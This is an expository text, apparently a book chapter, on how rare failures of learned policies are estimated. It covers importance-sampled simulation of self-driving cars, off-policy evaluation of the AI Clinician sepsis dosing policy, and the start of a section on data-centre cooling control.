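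### Making rare situations common

Most of those 100 million runs would be uneventful. Rare-event simulation saves runs by making dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator than in traffic, then correcting the result. The tester starts from a traffic model, which gives the probability of each situation on real roads. She makes dangerous situations more probable and runs the policy under the new probabilities. Each crash gets an importance weight, which is the run's probability under the traffic model divided by its probability in the test. She adds up the weights and divides the total by the number of runs.

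Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and 1% of these cut-ins end in a crash, so there is one crash per million runs. In 100 million ordinary runs, the tester would see about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. If she simulates a cut-in in half of all runs, she sees the same numbers in only 20,000 runs. To correct for the extra cut-ins, she gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The 100 weights total 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 runs again gives a crash rate of one in a million, with the same 10% standard error. At 16 minutes per run, one server could finish the test in about seven months.

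Now suppose the policy also crashes when low sun blinds its cameras. Nobody suspects this failure, which also happens once per million runs, so the true crash rate is two per million. In 20,000 runs the expected number of sun crashes is 0.02, so the tester will almost certainly see none. She will report one crash per million runs, plus or minus 10%, which is half the true rate.

Statisticians would still call her method unbiased, because the average over many such tests is correct. About one test in a hundred will include a sun crash in a run without a cut-in. The test makes runs without a cut-in half as frequent as they are in traffic, so each has a weight of about 2, and one crash with that weight raises the estimate to about fifty times the true rate. The other 99 tests give an estimate of half the true rate.

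The tester can't see the problem in her own data, because the crashes that would have widened her error bars never happened. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes how an estimate can be systematically too low, without any sign of it, if the sampling misses one of the regions where failures concentrate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating bounds on the failure rate instead of the rate itself, using a neural network that learns which conditions lead to failure. A cruder protection is to add ordinary runs. The tester needs about 3 million ordinary runs, 150 times as many as in the whole weighted test, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one sun crash.

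### Finding a crash and estimating how often crashes happen

A tester who only wants to find a crash doesn't need weights. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes searching for any failure, called falsification, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A search suits a developer who wants something to fix. A developer who finds the cut-in crashes but misses the sun crashes has still found a real problem. But a regulator can't tell from the resulting list of crashes how often they would happen. A search is also a poor way to find all of a policy's faults. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), search methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

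Estimation is much harder than search, and Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The tester in the cut-in example already knew which situation to favour, but these researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, had to discover it, and their finished policies failed too rarely to reveal much. One policy kept a simulated humanoid figure standing, and the figure fell in about one run in 110,000. Weaker versions of the policy, from earlier in training, had failed far more often, so the researchers trained a neural network on those records to predict the risk of failure from the starting conditions. These were the humanoid's initial posture and, for a second policy that drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, the shape of the track.

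To search for a failure, the researchers drew many starting conditions at random, ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, they scaled each starting condition's frequency by the square root of its predicted risk. The factor for a start with a 1% risk was therefore ten times the factor for a start with a 0.01% risk, although the risk was a hundred times higher. The square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right, and it keeps some seemingly safe starts in the test in case the predictions are wrong.

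| Task | Ordinary runs | Guided runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Driving: estimate the rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

For the humanoid, guided testing reduced the number of runs needed by a factor about ninety times larger for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate. A search can stop at the easiest failure, but an estimate has to cover all the failures that contribute much to the rate. Guided testing also helped when Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy. 36 of them never failed in ordinary testing and so could not be ranked, but guided testing led the researchers to a version more than three times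 as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because their simulators were fast. They found the true failure rates by making 5 million ordinary runs of the driving policy and 20 million of the humanoid one, which would be impractical at 16 minutes a run. Without such a check, the tester has to assume that early and late versions of a policy fail in related ways. If a fault appeared only late in training, the tester would probably underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This helps when the failures that guided tests neglect are fairly common, but ordinary testing finds very rare ones no faster than before.

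### Steering the surrounding traffic

Much of the danger on a road comes from other drivers, so the tester also has to choose how those drivers behave. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with six cars, one of them controlled by the policy being tested. The other five imitated human drivers, using behaviour learned from videos of traffic on that road. Each run began with random positions, angles, speeds and driving styles for the cars.

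The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find dangerous driving conditions. After each round of 5,000 simulated runs, the method picks out the 1% that came closest to a collision and makes conditions like theirs more likely in the next round. Near misses therefore guide the sampling before any crash occurs. By the end, the surrounding cars tended to box in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

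This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, far less than the 5,000-fold saving in the cut-in example. For a policy that relied on lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser), the adapting took 500,000 runs and the estimate took another 100,000. The rarest events measured happened about 12 times per million runs, and the weighted estimate had a standard error of 8.9 per million. Ordinary sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million. The method did better with a policy that also used camera images, where 70,000 runs in total gave the same precision as about 180,000 runs of ordinary sampling.

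The sampling may also have missed a cause of danger. O'Kelly and colleagues compared weighted and ordinary estimates at four levels of danger for each of two policies. The weighted estimate was lower in seven of the eight comparisons, and for each policy one of the gaps was about 2.5 standard errors. This could be due to chance, since comparisons for the same policy share runs, but a missed cause of danger would produce the same pattern.

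In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues claim much larger savings. In their simulator, the surrounding cars drive naturally almost all the time, but at critical moments a trained neural network can make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. To weight a run, they divide the natural probability of what the other cars did at each moment by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios together. Because the network does not alter the traffic at uncritical moments, nearly all the ratios equal 1 and the weights stay manageable. Such a network is hard to train because uncritical moments far outnumber critical ones. In one experiment, it learned to cause crashes only when they discarded the 99.3% of training steps that were uncritical.

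On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested policy crashed in about one run in 310 among the trained traffic and one in 6.3 million among natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of runs needed fell by a smaller factor because the weights differ from crash to crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. Without retraining, the same traffic also cut the runs needed to test another driving policy by a factor of about a thousand.

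Feng and colleagues checked this result against 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the crash rates agreed, both overall and by type of crash. This is the best check in any of the three experiments on a policy that crashes so rarely. But the natural runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the method could have neglected a cause of a tenth of all crashes without the check revealing it. An earlier variant of the method had this problem. When the network trained on runs that it had generated itself, crashes became more and more frequent, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

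Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Their estimates reached a 30% margin of error after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million runs per track, hence their claim of a 100,000-fold speed-up. Nobody can drive 20 million runs on a test track to check the estimates, and the margin of error is calculated from the same hundred or so runs. The result is mathematically guaranteed to be unbiased as long as every possible crash has some chance of appearing in the test, but a cause of crashes that didn't turn up in the runs would affect neither the estimate nor the margin.

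### From a simulated crash rate to a real one

A regulator who receives a simulated crash rate has to trust the traffic model as well as the sampling. In the cut-in example, each crash is weighted on the assumption that cut-ins happen in one run out of 10,000. If the true figure is one in 5,000, the real crash rate is twice the estimate, and more runs won't correct the error. O'Kelly and colleagues concede that a simulated rate is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, though a search can still find dangerous situations when the model is wrong. They also point out that recordings of human traffic don't show how people behave around self-driving cars.

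Liu and colleagues tried to make their simulated traffic realistic, including its crashes. They gave the simulated drivers lapses of attention and adjusted these until the crashes resembled those in five years of Michigan records. The simulation then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Because they had tuned the model to the same records, this agreement is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. It also covers only crashes between human drivers, and a self-driving car may get into dangerous situations that rarely appear in the records.

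In that traffic, Autoware.Universe crashed about three times per thousand miles, or 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The test also uncovered a previously unknown fault. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, the program changed its planned path and got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

This failure was convincing because the program would still be far more dangerous than people even if the simulation were wrong by a factor of ten, or even a hundred. Simulation is much less reliable for approving good policies than for rejecting bad ones. If a policy's simulated crash rate were 20% below the human rate, a 25% error in the traffic model would be enough to erase the advantage.

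A policy can behave differently in a simulator than in the world, and this simulation gap adds errors. Since Liu and colleagues bypassed the program's perception, their test couldn't have caught a misclassification like the one in Tempe. The simulator's physics can also be wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated car with a real one making the same rapid turn, and only this comparison revealed the simulator's defect. The simulated car rotated at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at 40, and the simulation involved sideways forces that no tyre can produce on asphalt.

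Simulated rates of rare crashes are nearly impossible to check directly against real driving. Checking a simulated rate of one crash per million runs would take millions of real runs, which the simulation was supposed to replace. Developers can instead compare common events, such as hard braking, and hope that a simulator that reproduces those accurately also reproduces crashes accurately. They can also combine real and simulated trials statistically, but this works best when the real trials include some failures.

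Fixing every fault that a simulator reveals makes a policy safer, but the simulator can then no longer measure the risk that remains. Suppose a policy crashes ten times per million miles, and the simulator can reproduce eight of those crashes. After the developer fixes the causes of those eight, the policy no longer crashes in simulation but still crashes twice per million miles on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, uses the term "false confidence" for what happens when a simulator is more benign than reality.

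### Simulators learned from recordings

Engineers used to build driving simulators mostly by hand, from maps, 3D models and equations of motion. Many developers now train world models instead. These are neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and how the car moves. This could narrow the gap in perception, because the policy gets realistic images that respond to its driving.

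Waymo (2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar data, and the company says it can simulate events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads at the time. Simulating rare events is useful for finding failures, but to estimate how often those failures will happen, Waymo would also need to know how often its cars will encounter such events, which a video generator can't determine.

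A learned simulator may also share the policy's blind spots. *HelloWorld* (2026) connects a world model to a separate driving model, so that each responds to the other's output. When the driving model leaves the recorded route, both models must extrapolate beyond the recordings, and the world model works from its own generated images. If hardly any recordings show someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the driving model may handle that situation badly and the world model may never generate it. The test would then miss the failure because both models lack the same data. Knight and Leveson similarly found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

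Other designs avoid some of this drift by simulating less. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), each simulation starts 1.2 seconds before the event of interest, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The images are more likely to stay accurate over such a short time. But the other road users can't react to the policy, and the test can't show whether the policy would have avoided the situation by slowing down earlier.

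So far, the published evidence supports using learned simulators to compare policies. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a test of six versions of a driving policy in the company's simulator and in real cars. The rankings matched for dangerous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, though, the 95% interval for the 0.88 correlation is about 0.24 to 0.99. A good ranking is also weak evidence that the simulated rates are accurate, because a simulator that showed half of every policy's dangerous lane changes would still rank the policies perfectly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, argues that developers should also have to prove that a simulator agrees with real driving, and should report rare events separately from average driving.

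### What regulators accept

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and combine the results in a safety case, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, so a manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible as well as that its car is safe.

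The rules don't set a maximum crash rate for the simulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft prescribed no single performance threshold. According to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. DO-178B, the guideline for aircraft software, takes a similar approach. This seems reasonable given how little a simulated crash rate can prove, but it leaves each authority to judge how far to trust a manufacturer's simulator.

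Monitoring after release can at least expose a simulator that is badly wrong about common crashes. If a manufacturer predicted one crash per million miles and its cars had twelve in the first 5 million, chance would be a poor explanation. If the prediction were correct, twelve or more crashes would happen in only about one of every 180 stretches of that length.

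## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy from records of other decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's harmful reaction to an infection. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The wrong dose of either can injure the patient. In septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone no longer keep blood pressure up, more than 40% of hospital patients die, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020). Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments, so intensive care units treat similar patients quite differently, and they record most of what they do. A developer can try to learn a better dosing policy from those records and then use additional records to estimate how well it would work.

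### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital to learn a treatment policy they called the AI Clinician. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign the patient at each step to one of 750 states. They grouped doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, including none, so the policy chooses among 25 actions at each step. A record scored +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

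From 80% of the records, the developers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. They calculated which action had the highest expected score in each state, ignoring transitions seen fewer than five times. They built 500 versions of the policy this way, chose one using the remaining 20% of the records, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, where the outcome measured was survival to discharge. They estimated an average score of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

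These scores are easier to judge as death rates. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough conversion that allows for later outcomes counting slightly less. For records of about 14 steps, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the true rate of 16.4%. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 corresponds to 1 or 2%. The developers did not claim an effect this large, and wrote only that even a small reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year. But an estimate that implies sepsis deaths would nearly disappear is a reason to look closely at the method.

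A direct test would give the policy's doses to some patients and ordinary care to others. If 19% of patients die under ordinary care and 17% would die under the policy, a trial would need about 11,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the policy instead raised the death rate to 21%, the same trial would cause about 116 extra deaths unless somebody stopped it early. Doctors run trials of this size, but they first want some evidence that the new treatment may be better. In their critique of the AI Clinician, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call it unethical to let a policy learn by trial and error on real patients.

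Old records are enough to check some medical software. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a model that predicted, with 77.8% accuracy, how much fluid patients would need on their second day in intensive care. Researchers could compare its predictions with what happened because the predictions had no effect on the patients. A dosing policy would have changed what happened, and the records don't show how patients would have fared on doses they never received.

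### Weighting a whole record

Some patients in the records received the doses that the policy would have chosen, and off-policy evaluation gives these patients more weight. The commuter in the earlier example made one choice per evening, but a sepsis record contains a series of choices, each of which affects the patient's next state.

Under any policy, the probability of a particular record is a product with two factors for each step. One is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded dose, and the other is the probability that the patient then moves to the recorded next state. The second factor depends on the patient's body and the dose but not on who chose the dose, so it is the same for both policies and cancels when one probability is divided by the other. If π_e is the target policy and π_b the doctors' policy, the weight of a record with T steps is

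w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. The ordinary estimate of the target policy's average score from N records with scores R is

(1/N) Σ wR

The weighted estimate, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Σ wR / Σ w

The ordinary estimate is correct on average but can vary widely. The weighted estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded scores, but it is biased when a few records carry most of the weight. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's score, whatever the target policy is. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how close an evaluation is to relying on a single record.

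The doctors' probabilities aren't in the records either, so researchers have to estimate them. The AI Clinician's training data contained about 200,000 steps, spread over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten steps per combination. Small errors in the estimates compound because a record's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a 15-step record is about four times too high.

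### Half a patient

A deterministic policy always chooses the same dose in a given state, so a patient's record gets zero weight if the doctor chose a different dose at even one step. If doctors choose the policy's dose half the time, the probability that a 15-step record agrees with the policy throughout is (1/2)¹⁵, or one in 32,768. With records from 17,000 patients, the expected number of usable records is about 0.5.

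There is about a 60% chance that she has no usable records. If she has exactly one, its weight is 32,768. If that patient survived, the ordinary estimate of the policy's survival rate is 32,768/17,000, or 193%. The weighted estimate is 100%, which looks more sensible but is still based on one patient's outcome. She would need about 3.3 million patients to expect a hundred usable records.

To avoid discarding records, the AI Clinician's developers softened their policy for the evaluation by assuming that it would choose its recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 doses the remaining 1%. Every record then has some weight, but in this example each disagreement still divides the weight by 99 (if doctors spread their other choices evenly). When no record agrees with the policy throughout, about eight records with a single disagreement carry most of the weight, and the effective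 sample size is about nine. Each of those eight patients received one dose that the policy would hardly ever give. The researcher could notice the problem by adding up the weights, which should total about 17,000 but come to only about 2,400.

Old records say much more about a policy that stays close to ordinary practice. If doctors adopt the policy's dose in a random share α of their decisions and otherwise decide as before, the effective sample size in this example is about 17,000/(1 + α²)¹⁵:

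| Share of decisions that follow the policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14,600 |
| 20% | 9,400 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

For this reason, Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate policies that resemble what doctors already do. But a small change in treatment probably has a small effect on survival, and smaller effects take more patients to detect.

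The researchers, three of whom had helped develop the AI Clinician, also counted how many records a real evaluation uses. They learned a deterministic policy from 80% of 19,275 sepsis patients in the same Boston database and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero, so the effective sample size could be at most 25. Even if all 25 counted equally, a measured death rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. A policy that always made the doctors' most common choice left 167 usable patients, whose records averaged 6 steps.

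### How many records a guarantee takes

A hospital deciding whether to use a policy needs a lower bound on its performance more than a best guess. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that guarantees such a bound at a stated confidence. The main obstacle is that enormous weights are possible even when none has appeared in the data. In a simulated task with 20 steps per run, the true scores lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted score could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest among 100,000 runs was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound an average, depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of −5.8 million.

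Thomas and colleagues solved this by capping the weighted scores at about 100. Capping can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the capped average also holds for the uncapped average. Their bound was 0.154, not far below the estimated average of 0.191.

The method still needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues applied it to a policy for choosing online advertisements, using a simulator they had trained on a large company's web traffic. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. They needed 2 million records from the existing policy to show with 95% confidence that the new one was better. Running the new policy on about 6,000 visitors would probably have been enough, by a rough calculation that treats clicks as independent and the old rate as known. The method needs more records partly because its guaranteed bound makes no assumption about how the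 scores are distributed. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight bound of this kind can require as many as 10 million trajectories.

The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day and could collect 2 million records within weeks, whereas the Boston hospital took more than a decade to accumulate 17,083 sepsis admissions. The AI Clinician's developers therefore used bootstrapping, which needs less data. They drew 2,000 random samples from their own records, allowing the same record to appear more than once, recalculated the estimate for each sample and looked at the spread. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) puts the reduction in data needed at about a factor of ten. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas and colleagues call such methods "semi-safe" because they depend on an assumption that is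 reasonable but false.

Bootstrapping can fail badly when only a few patients have most of the weight, because resampling can't produce a kind of patient who is missing from the data. If 25 patients matched the policy and all survived, every resample would contain only survivors and the interval would have no width, even though the exact 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 11%. Something like this may have happened to the AI Clinician. The middle half of the bootstrap estimates for its policy ran from 84.3 to 87.7. The range for the doctors' policy was wider, from 54.7 to 58.8, even though every record was direct evidence about that policy.

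The best of 500 versions may have scored highest by luck. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for a policy in one part of the data and testing a single candidate on the rest. The AI Clinician's developers got similar protection from their second set of hospitals. But testing on new patients doesn't remove errors caused by the evaluation method itself. When the developers held the AI policy fixed and varied their model of the doctors' behaviour, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66% of the time.

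### Filling the gaps with a model

A researcher can also build a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to calculate how the policy would do, instead of relying on records where the doctor's decisions matched the policy's. Every record then contributes, even if the doctor disagreed with the policy at every step. The estimate therefore varies much less, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

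*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports a check of its patient model. In a simulation of 2.5 million patients treated under the doctors' policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. The agreement is good, but it tests the model on the treatments that doctors usually gave. The AI policy often chooses other treatments, for which the model has less data.

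A model also tends to overestimate how well a policy will perform if the policy was optimised in that model. If twenty treatments all have a true death rate of 20%, and the records cover ten patients for each, there is a 90% chance that at least one treatment shows no deaths, and an optimiser will choose it. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the learned policy scored about 70 in the model. A score of 50 already meant that nobody died, and to reach 70, patients would also have had to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

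Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. The model makes a prediction for each patient, and the weights apply only to its errors. For a single decision, a record contributes

V̂(s) + w × [R − Q̂(s, a)]

where V̂(s) is the score that the model predicts if the target policy treats the patient, Q̂(s, a) is the score it predicts for the dose the patient actually received, and R is the actual score. If survival counts as 1, the model predicts 0.9 for both, the weight is 4 and the patient survives, the record contributes 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 instead of 4. A good model leaves small errors for the weights to multiply, so the estimate scatters less.

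Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to long records. They start at the last step and work backwards, using each corrected estimate as the outcome of the step before. The result is correct on average if either the weights or the model is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. But in a hospital, researchers estimate both from the same records, and both can be wrong for the same reason, such as the 750 states leaving out something important. If the doctor's first choice differs from that of a deterministic policy, the weight is zero and only the model's prediction remains. When few records match the policy, the method can't correct much of the model's overestimate of the policy's value.

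Gottesman and colleagues found that the learned policy appeared better than the doctors when they used a weighted form of the doubly robust estimator, but not when they used weights without a model. The policy was also unstable. They sorted patients into 100 states, and when they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 25 possible treatments, chance agreement would be about 4%, so the policies had something in common, but a patient's treatment would still have depended largely on the random start.

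### Reasons that nobody recorded

Surprisingly, the estimate without a model also made never giving fluids or vasopressors appear to be the best policy. Only untreated patients match that policy, and doctors mostly leave untreated the patients who aren't very ill. Importance weighting is meant to correct for this by giving a large weight to severely ill patients who went untreated, but there are hardly any of them, and the recorded state may not show who is severely ill.

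The second problem is hidden confounding, which arises when something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, 1,000 patients might have the same recorded state, but 500 of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside than their measurements suggest. She gives a drug to 80% of those 500 and to 20% of the others. The drug cuts the death rate by a fifth in both groups, from 50% to 40% among the patients who look worse and from 10% to 8% among the rest.

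| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked worse | 400 patients, 160 deaths | 100 patients, 50 deaths |
| Looked better | 100 patients, 8 deaths | 400 patients, 40 deaths |
| Death rate | 33.6% | 18% |

If nobody received the drug, 30% of patients would die, compared with the 25.8% who died under the doctor's care. A researcher who has only the recorded state would estimate 18%, because she sees that half of the patients received the drug and gives every untreated patient a weight of 2. The effective sample size of 500 is large enough that it wouldn't alert her to the error, and a million more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder. Researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of what influences treatment.

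Hidden confounding can also distort the learned policy. The policies in Gottesman and colleagues' experiments tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried on them, looked better. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) repeats the example as a warning.

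The AI Clinician's developers guarded against one version of the problem by excluding patients whose treatment appeared to have been withdrawn. When doctors judge that further treatment is futile, they may stop the vasopressors, and the patient then dies. A program trained on such records might attribute the death to stopping the drug, or to a high dose given beforehand. However, the developers had to infer withdrawal from the timing of the last dose and the death.

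Besides the estimated scores, the developers offered as evidence that patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones that doctors gave, so the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendations were mostly those who had received large doses.

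### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the odd result for untreated patients also appeared in the AI Clinician's own evaluation, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They concluded that the evaluation favours a policy that disagrees with doctors about the hardest cases, because those patients then drop out of the policy's estimate while their deaths still count against the doctors.

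Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients and that the same can't be true of the AI Clinician, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. With the first point, they concede that the method can rank a bad policy above the doctors. The second shows that the AI Clinician didn't simply learn to withhold drugs, but its estimate could still rest on unusually healthy patients. The AI learned its doses in the fitted model, without importance weights, so Jeter and colleagues overstate their case when they suggest that it learned to avoid hard cases to escape the weights. However, the developers used the weighted estimate to choose among the 500 versions, which could have favoured a version whose hard cases dropped out of the estimate.

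The developers also defended the policy as close to normal practice, saying that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen its recommended action more than 5% of the time. This shows that the individual actions weren't outlandish, but it doesn't mean that many records match a series of them. If doctors choose each of three successive recommendations 5% of the time, only one record in 8,000 matches all three.

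Researchers also disagreed about the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours because a doctor gave vasopressors. The average for that step may then look normal, and a program could learn that patients with normal blood pressure should receive the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Shorter steps would make the evaluation harder. With one-hour steps, sixty hours would contain 60 decisions instead of 15, and to leave as many matching records, doctors would have to agree with the policy 84% of the time at each step instead of 50%. Researchers were still studying the choice of step length in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

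Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the policy, and their version recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues rightly replied that the attempt used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, so it produced a different policy from a different population, and that one patient proves little. They also acknowledged that their own dose comparison averaged each patient's deviations, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having followed the policy perfectly.

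Because an estimate depends on so few patients, doctors could read the important records one by one. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) proposes showing them the recorded steps that most influence the result. Doctors could then spot a recording error or an implausible case, but they still would not see a reason for treatment that nobody wrote down.

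### From records to patients

The two sides were closer on whether the AI Clinician was ready for use than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and called for prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients from the start. They had also noted in their original paper that the program used some laboratory results before the doctors could have seen them. On a ward, it would have to make recommendations without those results.

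*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes an intermediate step, in which researchers showed clinicians 24 scenarios from the old Boston records, along with the AI Clinician's suggested doses, to study how the advice affected their prescriptions. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the experiment couldn't measure survival. But doctors' response to the advice matters because the policy on a ward would be what doctors decided after seeing the recommendation. If they followed it only some of the time, their policy would stay closer to past practice, and the old records would be better evidence about it.

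Some prospective results exist for simpler programs that warn of sepsis but don't choose doses. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a review, describes a study of one such program, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left it unaddressed. This is encouraging, but the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and their reasons may also have affected who survived. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the program's advice would avoid that problem. For a dosing policy expected to save two patients in a hundred, such a trial would again need about 11,600 patients.

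## Data-centre cooling: choosing a safe policy to gather the data

Nearly all the electricity used by the computers in a data centre turns into heat. Chillers (large refrigeration machines), pumps and cooling towers remove the heat, but they also use a lot of electricity. In 2018, Google announced that a learned policy was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. A bad cooling decision can overheat equipment or interrupt the services that run on it. Old records can't fully test such a policy, for much the same reasons as in the sepsis case. But an engineer at a cooling plant, unlike the sepsis researchers, can choose the policy that gathers the next batch of data.

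The first version of Google's cooling system only made recommendations, which DeepMind reported in 2016 had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live data centre. Some of the system's neural networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure an hour ahead to keep the plant within its limits. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand was too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that acts by itself. It makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 decisions a year, so testing a million decisions at one plant would take about 9.5 years. Ten plants could finish in one year, but DeepMind notes that every data centre has its own design and surroundings, so a good record at one plant is weaker evidence about another.

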